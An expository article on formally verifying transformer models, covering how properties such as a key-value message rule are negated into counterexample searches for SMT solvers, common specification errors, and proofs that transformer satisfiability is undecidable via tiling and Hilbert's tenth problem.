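# Formal verification of transformers by searching for inputs that violate a property

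## What is verified, and the concepts needed

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, or finding a case in which it fails. Engineers have traditionally applied it to computer programs and electronic circuits, and more recently to transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. To verify a transformer, an engineer specifies a precise requirement on its behaviour, then does a calculation that accounts for every input the requirement covers, including inputs nobody has ever typed.

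In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) considers neural networks open in principle to the methods used to verify programs because a network, though not written line by line, still follows a precise sequence of instructions. He thinks much of the difficulty is in defining "correct". We cannot formally define a picture of a dog, and if we could, we would hardly need an image classifier. Narrower requirements are easier to state. For example, a model that screens structured messages should accept only messages in which every key token is immediately followed by an approved value token. Bollig knows of only a few works that verify transformers.

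### The transformer as a function

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a finite alphabet, in practice words or pieces of words. Its weights stay fixed after training, so the same sequence produces the same output numbers, and one can treat the model as a mathematical function. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the computation layer by layer.

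The input layer replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that represents it, and adds another vector that depends only on the token's position. A rule about neighbouring tokens requires this positional information. Attention by itself ignores token order, so without position vectors or the masking described below, a model's output would not depend on the order of the earlier tokens.

Attention is the stage at which information moves between positions. From the vector at each position the model computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplication with a matrix of learned weights. These are internal vectors and have nothing to do with the key tokens and value tokens of the message rule. The score of position j as seen from position i is the scalar product of i's query and j's key, scaled by the length d of the key vector:

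score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) / √d

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / (sum of exp(score(i, m)) over all positions m)

Position i receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and another matrix converts this sum to the right dimension. In Bollig's example, softmax turns the scores 3, 7, 4 and 7 into weights of roughly 0.009, 0.484, 0.024 and 0.484. In exact arithmetic no weight is zero, so every token has some influence on the result.

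Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which reads only the highest-scoring positions. Unique hard attention picks one of them, such as the leftmost, and gives the weights 0, 1, 0, 0 in Bollig's example. Average hard attention splits the weight evenly between the tied positions and gives 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) reports that "hard attention" is used for both versions and that the average one is also called "saturated attention". Hard attention removes the exponentials, which makes proofs easier, but only softmax is in wide practical use among these variants. A theorem about one kind of attention may fail for another. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gives the example of majority, the task of deciding whether more than half of the symbols in a sequence are ones. Without masking, a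 transformer with unique hard attention cannot do this for sequences of every length, but the limit behind that result does not apply to softmax attention.

A layer usually runs several attention heads in parallel and adds their results to the vector already at each position. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds constants, replaces every negative number with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The layer adds this result to the vector as well. The model repeats these steps for each layer, with different weights. Real models also rescale the vectors between steps, which is called layer normalisation. Many theoretical treatments leave it out, although Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that it can drastically change what a transformer can compute, depending on how it is modelled.

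At the end, the output layer takes one vector, typically the one at the last position, and converts it into an answer.

This description is idealised in two ways. The function has no maximum input length, whereas a real model has a finite context window. The mathematics also often assumes exact numbers, whereas a computer rounds. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that, because of rounding, the value of a floating-point sum can depend on the order in which the machine adds the terms. The model as it runs is therefore a single well-defined function only if that order is fixed.

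### Acceptors and generators

The same stack of layers can serve two purposes, and what one can ask of the model depends on which it is.

An acceptor reads a complete sequence and gives a yes or no answer, as a spam filter does. Its output layer computes a number between 0 and 1 from the final vector, and the model accepts the sequence if that number is at least 1/2. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) describes an acceptor more simply, as a device that maps each string to 1 or 0. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) write T(w) = 1 when the transformer T accepts the sequence w. Acceptors are usually encoders, in which every position can attend to every other.

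A generator, such as the model behind a chatbot, reads the beginning of a sequence and gives a probability for each possible next token. Some procedure chooses one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until a special end token appears. Generators are usually decoders, which use masking so that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The model computes the probabilities deterministically, but choosing the token often involves a random draw. A requirement on the generated text must therefore either specify how tokens are chosen, for example by always taking the most likely one, or be stated in terms of probabilities.

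A generator can be turned into an acceptor. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reserves one token as a signal and counts an input as accepted if the model ever generates that token. A simpler conversion runs the generator for one step and accepts the input if a particular token gets the highest score.

Most theorems concern acceptors, while most deployed language models are generators, and the two can differ in what they can express. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) compares them. With unique hard attention that breaks ties to the right, acceptors and generators define the same sets of sequences if probabilities are ignored. With ties broken to the left, or with softmax attention at fixed precision, generators can express strictly more. Intermediate tokens increase the difference, because a model that can write out many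 steps before answering is more powerful than one that must answer at once.

### Properties, domains and counterexamples

A property is a precise requirement that a model's behaviour must meet on every input in a stated set, called the domain. A claim is incomplete without its domain, because "Every accepted message obeys the key-value rule" could cover messages of any length, or only sequences of up to seven tokens from an alphabet of six symbols. A counterexample is an input in the domain on which the model breaks the property, and one is enough to refute the claim.

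Testing checks a sample of the inputs in a domain, while verification covers all of them. Suppose a model breaks a rule on exactly one of the 335,922 non-empty sequences in the small domain just mentioned. A tester who draws 10,000 sequences at random will miss the faulty one about 97 times in 100. The tester could instead run the model on every sequence, and exhaustive testing of a finite domain amounts to a proof. This quickly becomes impractical as the domain grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 8 × 10³² sequences of length seven, and a domain with no limit on length is infinite. Passing many tests may be good reason for confidence, particularly if the tests resemble real use, but it proves nothing about untested inputs, which are the ones an adversary will look for.

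The word "robustness" has two uses in this literature. Sälzer and colleagues apply it to the key-value rule, calling a model robust if it obeys a rule on all inputs. More commonly, robustness means that the output for one given input stays the same when that input changes slightly. Bollig's example is an image classifier whose output should not change when the picture changes slightly. For text, the changes might replace a few words with synonyms. The perturbation region is the set of permitted changed versions of the input. If f is the model and x the original input, the requirement is that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the region around x.

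This local robustness also fits the definition of a property, with the much smaller perturbation region as its domain. A proof that replacing words with synonyms does not change the classification of one film review does not show that the same holds for other reviews, or that the original classification was correct.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a given model has a given property. It is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property.

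Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "not proved" is sound, and one that always answers "proved" is complete. Sälzer and colleagues call a fully automatic method with both qualities the "holy grail" of the field, and say that all the methods they found for verifying transformers were incomplete.

For safety, soundness matters more than completeness, because a false proof is worse than none. A sound but incomplete verifier can still be very useful, since any property it proves does hold. If it fails to prove a property, the user has no counterexample to examine and cannot tell whether the model violates the property or the method is too coarse. Soundness also depends on how the verifier represents the model. A proof that is correct for exact numbers may not hold for the rounded arithmetic on the chip.

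### Decidability and running time

A sound and complete verifier can exist only if the verification question is decidable, meaning that some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every instance. Here an instance is a particular transformer, and the question might be whether it accepts at least one sequence. This question is undecidable for sufficiently expressive classes of transformer, so no single method works for the whole class. It may still be possible to settle the question for a particular model.

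Decidable questions can still take impossibly long. Complexity theory sorts them by how the required time or memory grows with the size n of the instance, here the number of bits needed to write the transformer down. Growth is polynomial if a fixed power of n, such as n³, bounds it. It is exponential if it resembles 2ⁿ, and doubly exponential if the exponent is itself exponential. Four classes matter for transformers:

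| Class | Problems in the class | Worst-case time with known general methods |
|---|---|---|
| NP | A "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time | Exponential |
| PSPACE | A polynomial amount of memory is enough | Exponential |
| NEXPTIME | A "yes" has a certificate that may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time | Doubly exponential |
| EXPSPACE | An exponential amount of memory is enough | Doubly exponential |

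Each class contains the ones above it. Finding a counterexample of modest length is a typical NP problem, because the counterexample is the certificate and running the model on it is the check. The difficulty is finding it among exponentially many candidates. In NEXPTIME, even writing down the certificate may take exponential time. For n = 20, the exponential 2ⁿ is about a million, a small number of steps for a computer, while the doubly exponential 2^(2ⁿ) has more than 315,000 digits.

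A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. How certain it is that a hard problem takes long to solve depends on the class. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. By contrast, mathematicians have proved that NEXPTIME contains problems outside NP. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that deciding whether a transformer with unique hard attention accepts no sequence is EXPSPACE-complete, and they note that under standard assumptions EXPSPACE-complete problems need at least doubly exponential time. An algorithm can answer the same question in polynomial time for deterministic finite automata, which are much simpler devices that also read symbols and accept or reject.

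These statements all concern the worst case, and many practical instances are far easier. For example, programs now routinely solve many large instances of the standard NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables.

### What an SMT solver returns

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers extend such programs from pure logic to arithmetic. The user supplies constraints on unknowns, which may be truth values, integers, real numbers or fixed-length bit strings, and the solver searches for values that meet all the constraints. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) specifies an input language that many solvers share.

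A solver gives one of three answers, which are explained in *SMT Solver Outputs*, a documentation page for the widely used solver cvc5. "Sat", for satisfiable, means that some values meet the constraints, and the user can ask the solver to print a set of such values, called a witness. Given the constraints that x is an even integer, greater than 2 and less than 5, a solver answers "sat" with the witness x = 4. If the user adds the constraint that x is greater than 4, the answer becomes "unsat". This means that no values meet the constraints, which is a much stronger result than failing to find any. The third answer, "unknown", can occur, for instance, when the constraints contain phrases such as "for every x". Neither "unknown" nor a run that the user stops because it is taking too long shows whether a solution exists.

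For verification, the unknowns are the input tokens, and the constraints describe both the model's computation and a violation of the property. A witness is a candidate counterexample, and "unsat" proves that the property holds on the whole domain if the constraints describe the model faithfully.

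## Writing a requirement as a search for a violating input

The key-value property is a claim about every message a model accepts, but a solver looks for a single input that meets its constraints. Sälzer and colleagues therefore negate the property. For a model T, a set of keys K and a set of approved values V, they ask whether there is a sequence w with T(w) = 1 in which some key from K is not immediately followed by a value from V.

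The negation of "every key has an approved value" is "some key lacks an approved value". An easy mistake is to write "no key has an approved value", and a search based on that would miss every message that contains both a correct key and a faulty one.

### The sequences that break the rule

Let Σ be the alphabet, Σ* the set of all finite sequences over it, and Σ∖V the tokens that are not approved values. A key can lack a value because some other token follows it. The sequences in which this happens have the form

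Σ* K (Σ∖V) Σ*

which means any tokens, then a key, then a token that is not an approved value, then any tokens. A key can also lack a value because the message ends there:

Σ* K

The violating set is the union of the two. A key at the very end is easy to overlook. The rule "no unapproved token may follow a key" misses it because nothing follows a final key, so a message that breaks off after a field name would count as correct. Some systems append an end marker to every message. If the marker is not in V and the domain contains only sequences that end with it, a key at the end of a message is followed by a token outside V, and the longer pattern is enough.

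A finite automaton with three states recognises the violating set. It reads the tokens one at a time, starting in the state "fine":

| Current state | Next token is a key | Next token is an approved value | Next token is anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Just after a key | Fine | Fine |
| Just after a key | Violated | Fine | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A sequence breaks the rule if the automaton ends in "violated" or "just after a key". The table assumes that no token is both a key and an approved value. If a token were both, reading it just after a key would have to leave the automaton in "just after a key", because the token supplies the approved value that the previous key required and is also a new key.

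For a small example, take the alphabet {k, a, b, x}, where k is the only key, a and b are the approved values, and x is any other token. The only violating sequence of length 1 is k. At length 2 there are five: kk, kx, ak, bk and xk. To count longer ones, it is simpler to count the sequences that obey the rule. Such a sequence begins either with one of the three tokens other than k, or with k and one of its two values, and the rest must obey the rule too. If f(n) is the number of obedient sequences of length n, then

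f(n) = 3 f(n−1) + 2 f(n−2), with f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 3.

This gives 3, 11 and 39 for the first three lengths, and subtraction gives the number of violating inputs. The last column below counts the violating inputs that remain if the specification omits the final key.

| Length | All sequences | Violating | Violating, with the final key forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
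| 3 | 64 | 25 | 14 |

At this size, the violating sequences are easy to list, and running the model on all 31 of them would settle the matter for messages of up to three tokens. At length 10, 764,909 of about a million sequences are violating, and running the model on all of those is still feasible. With the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of that length, far too many to run.

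### Joining the rule to the model

The same sequence has to satisfy the constraints for both the model and the rule. A solver can easily enforce this because both sets of constraints can refer to the same unknown tokens w₁, …, wₙ. One set describes the model's computation and requires that T(w) = 1. The other introduces unknowns s₀, …, sₙ for the automaton's states. It fixes s₀ as "fine", requires each later state to follow from the previous state and the current token according to the table, and requires the last state to be "violated" or "just after a key". For a seven-token message, this adds eight unknowns with three possible values each. The model needs a score for every pair of positions that can attend to each other, in every head of every layer, so the rule is a very small part of the whole problem.

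One can also build the rule into the model, which is more useful for theory. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that any formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) translates in polynomial time into a transformer with unique hard attention that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying the formula. LTL is a logic for statements about positions in a sequence. In their notation, Q_k is true at a position that holds the token k, Y φ is true if φ held at the position just before, and P φ is true if φ held at some earlier position. The formula has to be true at the last position. For the four-symbol example, the violation is

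lapse = ¬(Q_a ∨ Q_b) ∧ Y Q_k

violation = Q_k ∨ lapse ∨ P lapse

where ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or". A lapse is a token other than a or b directly after a k. The sequence breaks the rule if its last token is k, or if a lapse occurs at the last position or earlier.

The translation gives each part of the formula its own coordinate in the vectors, which is 1 at the positions where that part is true and 0 elsewhere. The input layer supplies the coordinates for Q_k, Q_a and the other symbols. Logical connectives are computed from coordinates at the same position, with "not p" as 1 − p and "p and q" as max(0, p + q − 1). Attention handles statements about earlier positions. Both Y and P are special cases of an operator called "since". The formula φ S ψ is true if ψ held at some earlier position and φ has held at every position in between. An attention head finds the most recent earlier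 position at which ψ is true or φ is false, and copies the value of ψ from there. If that value is 1, φ has held at every position since. If it is 0, φ failed at that position, so no earlier position where ψ held can make the formula true. For Y, φ is always false, so the head reads the position just before. For P, φ is always true, so the head finds the latest earlier position where ψ holds.

The key-value property therefore needs two attention layers, one for Y and one for P, however many keys there are. A longer list of keys or values only lengthens the "or" in the formula. Suppose these layers produce a number v at the last position, which is 1 for a violating sequence and 0 otherwise, and that the original model accepts when its output y is positive. The joined model accepts when the smaller of y and v is positive. It can compute this minimum as

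min(y, v) = y − max(0, y − v)

which a feed-forward network can do. The joined model accepts exactly the counterexamples. Whether the original model obeys the rule is now the same as whether the joined model accepts nothing, which is an instance of the satisfiability problem.

Because the addition is so small, the difficulty comes almost entirely from the model and depends on the class of transformer. Sälzer and colleagues also assume this when they interpret their results, although they warn that checking more complex specifications may take more computation than checking simple satisfiability. The translation by Bergsträßer and colleagues applies only to unique hard attention. Adding its layers to a softmax model produces a mixture that theorems about either kind alone may not cover. LTL cannot express some rules, such as that a message contains an even number of keys, but a two-state automaton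 can express that one, so the solver constraints still work for it. No finite automaton can express rules that require unlimited counting, such as balanced brackets, so these need something like a counting program.

### The same rule for a generator

For a generator, the rule has to be about the text it writes. Suppose it uses greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score, and let p be a prompt and c₁, …, cₘ a continuation of at most some fixed length. The model emits this continuation if, for every i from 1 to m,

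cᵢ is the highest-scoring next token after p, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁.

If the continuation is already given, a single forward pass over the prompt and the continuation is enough to check it, although generating it takes m runs, each of which depends on the one before. Because of masking, the scores after p, c₁ and c₂ are the same whether or not c₃ is present, so the single pass gives the scores for all m steps, apart from possible differences in rounding. The check is then whether each token of the continuation has the highest score at its step. In a search, the prompt and the continuation are both unknown, and the constraints require that greedy decoding produces the continuation and that the continuation breaks the rule. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a ten-token continuation, the greedy condition alone requires about half a million comparisons of scores. The specification must also state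 which token is chosen in a tie.

The start and end of the checked text need more care than they did for an acceptor. A prompt may already contain a faulty key that the model did not generate, so the automaton should start at the end of the prompt. Its starting state should be "just after a key" if the prompt's last token is a key and "fine" otherwise. A key followed by the model's end token is a violation, because the model ended its output without giving an approved value, but a key that is the last token within the length limit is not, because the next token might have been an approved value.

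A simpler version of the rule requires the highest-scoring token after any sequence ending in a key to be an approved value. Checking a sequence against it takes only one prediction. If users may type any prompt, this version is equivalent to the longer one for texts up to the same total length, because a user could type any sequence after which the model goes wrong. If prompts must follow a template, the simpler version can fail on a sequence that the model would never reach, but if it holds on all sequences up to the relevant length, the longer version also holds.

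In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) also verifies single next-token decisions, comparing only a few candidate tokens. In one task, the model must close a quotation, and the specification considers only whether the single or the double quotation mark scores higher. This leaves much less to verify, but a third token could score higher than both, so Somani treats the choice of candidates as part of the claim and makes no claim about the full vocabulary. For the key-value property, comparing only the approved values would make the check meaningless, because one of them would always score highest and every model would pass.

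None of this applies directly to random sampling. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary can always produce a violation, so the requirement has to limit the probability of a violation.

### Other properties of the same form

Many other requirements can be negated in the same way. They differ mainly in how many copies of a model the search has to describe.

| Requirement | What the search looks for | Models in the constraints |
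|---|---|---|
| Any suspicious symbol causes rejection | An accepted sequence that contains one | One |
| A given set of error symbols together causes rejection | An accepted sequence that contains all of them | One |
| Two models are equivalent | A sequence that one accepts and the other rejects | Two different models |
| Irrelevant changes do not affect the decision | Two related inputs with different decisions | Two copies of one model |

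The example of suspicious symbols comes from Alsmann and Lange's *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025). State space models are sequence models that update a running state instead of using attention, but the method of negation does not depend on the architecture. If E is the set of suspicious symbols, the sequences to search are Σ* E Σ*, which a two-state automaton recognises. Alsmann and Lange write of inputs "containing some symbols of E", and anyone writing a specification would have to decide whether a single one is enough.

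Sets of error symbols are useful for explaining a model as well as for verifying it. Sälzer and colleagues imagine a spam filter and look for a minimal set of indicators that guarantees rejection. To test a candidate set, one searches for an accepted message that contains every indicator in it. Finding such a message shows that the indicators are not enough, although Sälzer and colleagues write that it certifies the candidate. The candidate is confirmed if no such message exists. To find a minimal set, one can start with all the indicators, remove them one at a time, and put an indicator back whenever its removal lets a message through. With 20 indicators this takes at most 21 searches, including one to check that the full set works. Nothing more can be removed from the resulting set, though a different set might be smaller.

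The size of a rule can depend on how it is written. In LTL, the rule that a message contains all 20 indicators is a list of 20 conditions joined by "and". A deterministic automaton that checks the same rule needs 2²⁰ states, or about a million, because it must track which indicators have already appeared.

Checking equivalence is useful when an engineer has compressed or simplified a model and wants to know whether its behaviour has changed. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) compare small programs that stand in for transformers. They combine two programs so that they share only the input variable. To check inclusion, they require that, at the end of the word, the second program accepts if the first does. If the check fails, the tool returns a word that the first program accepts and the second rejects. A similar encoding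 checks equality. Inclusion is the general form of the key-value property: if the second program accepts exactly the messages that obey the rule, passing the check shows that the first accepts only those messages. Equivalence is at least as hard to check as satisfiability because, as Bergsträßer and colleagues point out, a model accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to a fixed transformer that rejects everything.

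The last row of the table is what Somani calls task-relevant invariance. The user declares a relation R between inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter, and the property is that related inputs x and x′ get the same decision:

for all x and x′ in the domain, if R(x, x′) then decision(x) = decision(x′).

In the quotation task, for example, R might relate two prompts with the same opening mark and different words after it. A counterexample is a pair of inputs, so the constraints must describe the computation twice, once for each input. Invariance does not imply correctness, because a model that always chose the double quotation mark would be invariant.

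Somani also extracts circuits, which are the parts of a model that carry out a particular task, and checks whether each connection in a circuit is necessary. A connection is necessary if deleting it changes the decision on at least one input. The solver's answers therefore have the reverse meaning here, since a witness proves that the connection is necessary and "unsat" proves that it isn't.

### Errors in the specification

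A solver can prove only the property it is given, which may not be the one the engineer intended. The simplest such failure is a vacuous pass. A model that rejects every message obeys the key-value property, since it accepts no message with a faulty key. So does a model that rejects all messages containing a key and accepts the rest, though it would be useless as a filter. Two further searches can expose these cases, one for any accepted sequence and one for an accepted sequence that contains a key. Both should return "sat". A stronger requirement is that the model accept every message that obeys the rule. A counterexample to this requirement is a correct message that the model rejects. Together, this requirement and the original property determine the model's decision on every input.

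A specification can also be subtly too weak. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, train small transformers to list the distinct values in a sequence from most to least frequent. Equally frequent values must be listed in the order they first appear in the input, so the correct answer for 0, 1, 1, 2 is 1, 0, 2. A specification that required only decreasing frequency would also allow 1, 2, 0, so a program that got every tie wrong could pass.

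Tokenization causes a problem particular to language models, because people write rules about words or field names while the model reads tokens. A field name such as "user_id" may be one token in one model and several in another, and many tokenizers use different tokens for a word with and without a space before it. If K contains only one of these forms, the automaton stays in "fine" when the name appears in another form. The solver may then return "unsat" even though the model accepts messages that anyone would recognise as faulty.

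A safer method is to write the automaton for characters and derive the token automaton from it. For each state and each token, one can run the token's characters through the character automaton from that state and record the state it ends in. The token automaton has the same states as the character automaton and accepts the same texts however the tokenizer splits them. It needs more than three states, though, because it must track partly spelled names and values.

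The search domain can also be too large. A search over all token sequences includes some that the tokenizer never produces, such as a common word spelled out in single letters. A counterexample of this kind is a real threat only if an attacker can submit tokens directly. If users can submit only text, the engineer should convert the counterexample to text, tokenize it again, and check whether the same tokens come back. If they do not, the search has to exclude such sequences.

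## Why no algorithm answers the question for every transformer

Checking whether a model obeys the key-value rule amounts to checking whether a transformer accepts at least one sequence, a problem called satisfiability. Sälzer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve this problem for every transformer in a class modelled on those that theorists commonly study. Their proof starts from a puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general, and turns each instance of it into a transformer that accepts exactly the solutions to that instance. An algorithm that decided satisfiability for all these transformers would also solve the puzzle, so no such algorithm can exist.

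### A tiling puzzle that can simulate a computer

The puzzle is to fill a triangle with tiles. Row 0 has one cell, and each row below it has one more cell than the row above. A tiling system consists of a finite set of tile types, a list H of pairs that may stand side by side, a list V of pairs that may stand one above the other, an initial tile and a final tile. The question is whether a triangle of some height can be filled so that the top cell holds the initial tile, the last cell of the bottom row holds the final tile, every side-by-side pair is in H, and every vertical pair is in V.

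For example, take the types s, a, b and f, with s as the initial tile and f as the final one. Let H contain the pairs ab, bb and bf, and let V contain sa, ab and bb, with the upper tile written first. Only a can go below s, and only b can go to the right of a, so row 1 must be a, b. It does not end in f, so the triangle needs another row. Only b can go below a or below b, and f can follow b, which gives a solution:

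| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | s | | |
| Row 1 | a | b | |
| Row 2 | b | b | f |

Without the pair bb in V, nothing could go below the b in row 1, and there would be no solution of any height.

Such small systems are easy to settle by hand, but larger ones can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each row describes the machine at one moment, including the contents of its memory tape. A triangle has enough room because a machine that starts at the left end of an empty tape can change at most i cells in i steps. Each tile represents three adjacent tape cells. H requires overlapping triples to agree, and V allows only the changes that the machine's instructions would produce. The final tile marks a machine that has stopped, so a solution exists exactly when the machine eventually halts.

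No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts. Suppose a program D could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. One could then write a program that takes a program's text and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own text. The new program runs forever if D outputs "halts" and stops otherwise. When the new program is given its own text, D's output about it is wrong either way. Sälzer and colleagues rely on van Emde Boas's *The Convenience of Tilings* (1997) for the undecidability of the triangular puzzle.

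### Recovering the triangle from a sequence

Listing a tiling's tiles row by row from the top turns it into an input, so the example becomes the six-token sequence s a b b b f. The transformer's alphabet is the set of tile types, so its possible inputs include sequences that stop in the middle of a row or contain forbidden pairs, and it has to reject all of these.

To do so, it needs the row and column of each token. Number the positions from 0, and let

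T(j) = 0 + 1 + … + j = j(j + 1)/2

be the running sum up to j. Row r begins at position T(r), because the rows above it contain 1 + 2 + … + r cells. A token at position p in row r is therefore in column p − T(r), and r is the largest number for which T(r) ≤ p.

The input layer gives the token at position p the vector

(first, 1, p, T(p), tile)

where "first" is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else, and "tile" is a number for the tile type. In the first layer, a single attention head gives position j, as seen from p, the score

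−max(0, T(j) − p).

The score is 0 if T(j) ≤ p and negative otherwise. Positions 0, 1, …, r tie for the highest score, and average hard attention divides its weight evenly among them. The head averages the coordinate "first" over these r + 1 positions and gets 1/(r + 1), because the coordinate is 1 at only one of them.

The second layer turns this fraction back into a row number. Its score is −|(j + 1)/(r + 1) − 1|, which is highest at j = r. The head copies the position number and the running sum from there, which are r and T(r), and the feed-forward network computes the column p − T(r). For the example, this gives:

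| Position | Token | Positions averaged in layer 1 | Average | Row | Column | Position of the tile below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | b | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | b | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | none |
| 4 | b | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 5 | f | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 | none |

As printed, the formulas in the paper's appendix number positions from 1 and put the first tile in row 1. Numbering from 0 corrects this error.

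### Checking the tiles and collecting the results

The tiles before and after the one at position p are at p − 1 and p + 1. The tile below it is at p + r + 1, because r − c cells remain in the current row after column c, and c cells come before column c in the next row. All three positions are linear functions of numbers already stored at position p. A head with the score −|f − j| attends to the position j nearest to any such value f, and the third layer has three such heads.

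At the edges of the sequence, the nearest existing position takes the place of a missing one. The head for p − 1 attends to the first token itself when p = 0, and the head for p + 1 attends to the last token itself when p is the last position. The feed-forward network can therefore recognise both ends by comparing position numbers. At every position it computes a set of numbers that are 0 if the following conditions hold and positive if they do not:

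- The first token is the initial tile, and the last token is the final tile.
- The last token has equal row and column numbers, so the bottom row is complete.
- Unless a token is the last in its row, it forms a pair in H with the next token.
- If there is a row below, the token forms a pair in V with the tile beneath it.

H and V are finite lists, so a small network can test exactly whether a pair belongs to them.

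In the fourth layer, the last position averages each of these numbers over the whole sequence and adds the averages to get a total v. The output is max(0, 1 − v), where 1 means acceptance, so the transformer accepts only if v = 0. If the third b in the example is changed to an a, the sequence contains two pairs that are not in H and one that is not in V. These three violations over six positions give v = 1/2, so the transformer rejects the sequence.

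The transformer thus accepts some input exactly when the tiling system has a solution. Only the tests in the third layer depend on the tiling system, so a program can write out the transformer for any given one. Four layers are therefore enough to make satisfiability undecidable.

The same construction shows that the key-value property is undecidable for this class. Let the final tile be the only key. Every sequence that the transformer accepts ends with this tile, so no approved value follows the last key and the sequence violates the property. The transformer therefore satisfies the property exactly when the tiling system has no solution.

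### What the construction assumes

Sälzer and colleagues limited the expressive power of their class of transformers as much as they could while keeping the problem undecidable, but the class still differs from ordinary transformers. Its members use average hard attention, and their position embeddings contain running sums that grow without limit. They also pass each score through a small feed-forward network before comparing the scores, whereas a standard transformer uses the scalar product of query and key directly.

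Only the first layer, where all positions up to r have to tie, needs the additional network on the scores. In later layers, a head can find the position nearest to f using the score 2fj − j², which is largest when j is the whole number nearest to f. A scalar product can compute this score because the embedding supplies j² in the form 2T(j) − j.

The tiling proof would also work without the averaging. Unique hard attention that breaks ties to the right would pick position r directly in the first layer, and in the last layer it could pick a position with a violation if there is one. Satisfiability is nevertheless decidable for the unique hard attention transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues study, because these have no position embeddings and get information about order only from masking. The tiling proof therefore depends on the running sums. It would still work with masking, since a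 decoder could make the same comparisons backwards, with the previous tile at p − 1 and the tile above at p − r.

Limiting the precision does not help either if the limit grows with the input. Theorists often study log-precision transformers, in which the number of bits per value is proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length n, and this is enough precision for the construction. Position numbers need about log₂ n bits, and running sums need about twice as many. A few bits more than log₂ n are enough to make the fractions accurate enough for the second layer to find the right row, and to keep a single violation, which averages to 1/n, from rounding to zero.

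Sälzer and colleagues use roughly 4 log₂ n + 2 bits in total for an input of length n, so doubling the length adds only four bits. If there are no more tile types than cells, their formula allows triangles of four rows with 16 bits, 20 rows with 32 bits and 331 rows with 64 bits. Any fixed number of bits limits the height of the tilings the transformer can check. Logarithmic precision removes this limit, and the puzzle covers triangles of every height.

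The paper leaves open whether the result also holds for softmax. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every position some weight, so a head cannot put all its weight on one tile.

### Undecidability from counting alone

Bergsträßer and colleagues mention a later result that answers this question. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that satisfiability is undecidable for transformers with just two attention layers, no position embeddings and no masking, both for average hard attention and for softmax. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the precision in this result as "finite but unbounded", meaning that each computation uses finitely many bits but no single limit covers all inputs. A logarithmic number of bits is again enough.

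Such a transformer has no information about the order of its tokens, apart from an end marker, but it can count them. The proof uses the counts as unknowns in an equation. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a method that decides whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Matiyasevich, building on work by Davis, Putnam and Robinson, proved that no such method exists.

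Suppose the equations are xy = 6 and x = y + 1, where x and y are the numbers of times that two tokens, also called x and y, occur in the input. Three x's, two y's and the end marker make a sequence of length N = 6. The first attention layer averages over all positions and finds the proportions x/N = 3/6, y/N = 2/6 and 1/N = 1/6. At each position, the feed-forward network then keeps the number x/N if the token there is a y, and replaces it with 0 otherwise. The second layer averages these results:

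(y × x/N) / N = xy/N² = 6/36.

The end marker, which occurs exactly once, yields 1/N² in the same way. Since x and y are whole numbers, xy − 6 is either zero or at least 1 in size, so the network only has to test whether xy/N² differs from 6/N² by less than 1/N². It tests x = y + 1 similarly, using the proportions from the first layer. This transformer accepts only the ten orderings of three x's and two y's.

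Two layers can multiply only two counts together, but this is enough because one can rewrite any polynomial equation as a system of equations with at most two factors per term. Each intermediate product becomes a new unknown with its own token.

Every attention score in this construction is 0, so every position gets the same weight. Softmax and average hard attention therefore give identical results, and one proof covers both. With a single layer of average hard attention, a transformer without position embeddings can compare only weighted sums of counts, and satisfiability is decidable. Whether it is decidable for a single softmax layer remains open. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that undecidability extends even to C-RASP, a simple language for counting programs closely related to transformers.

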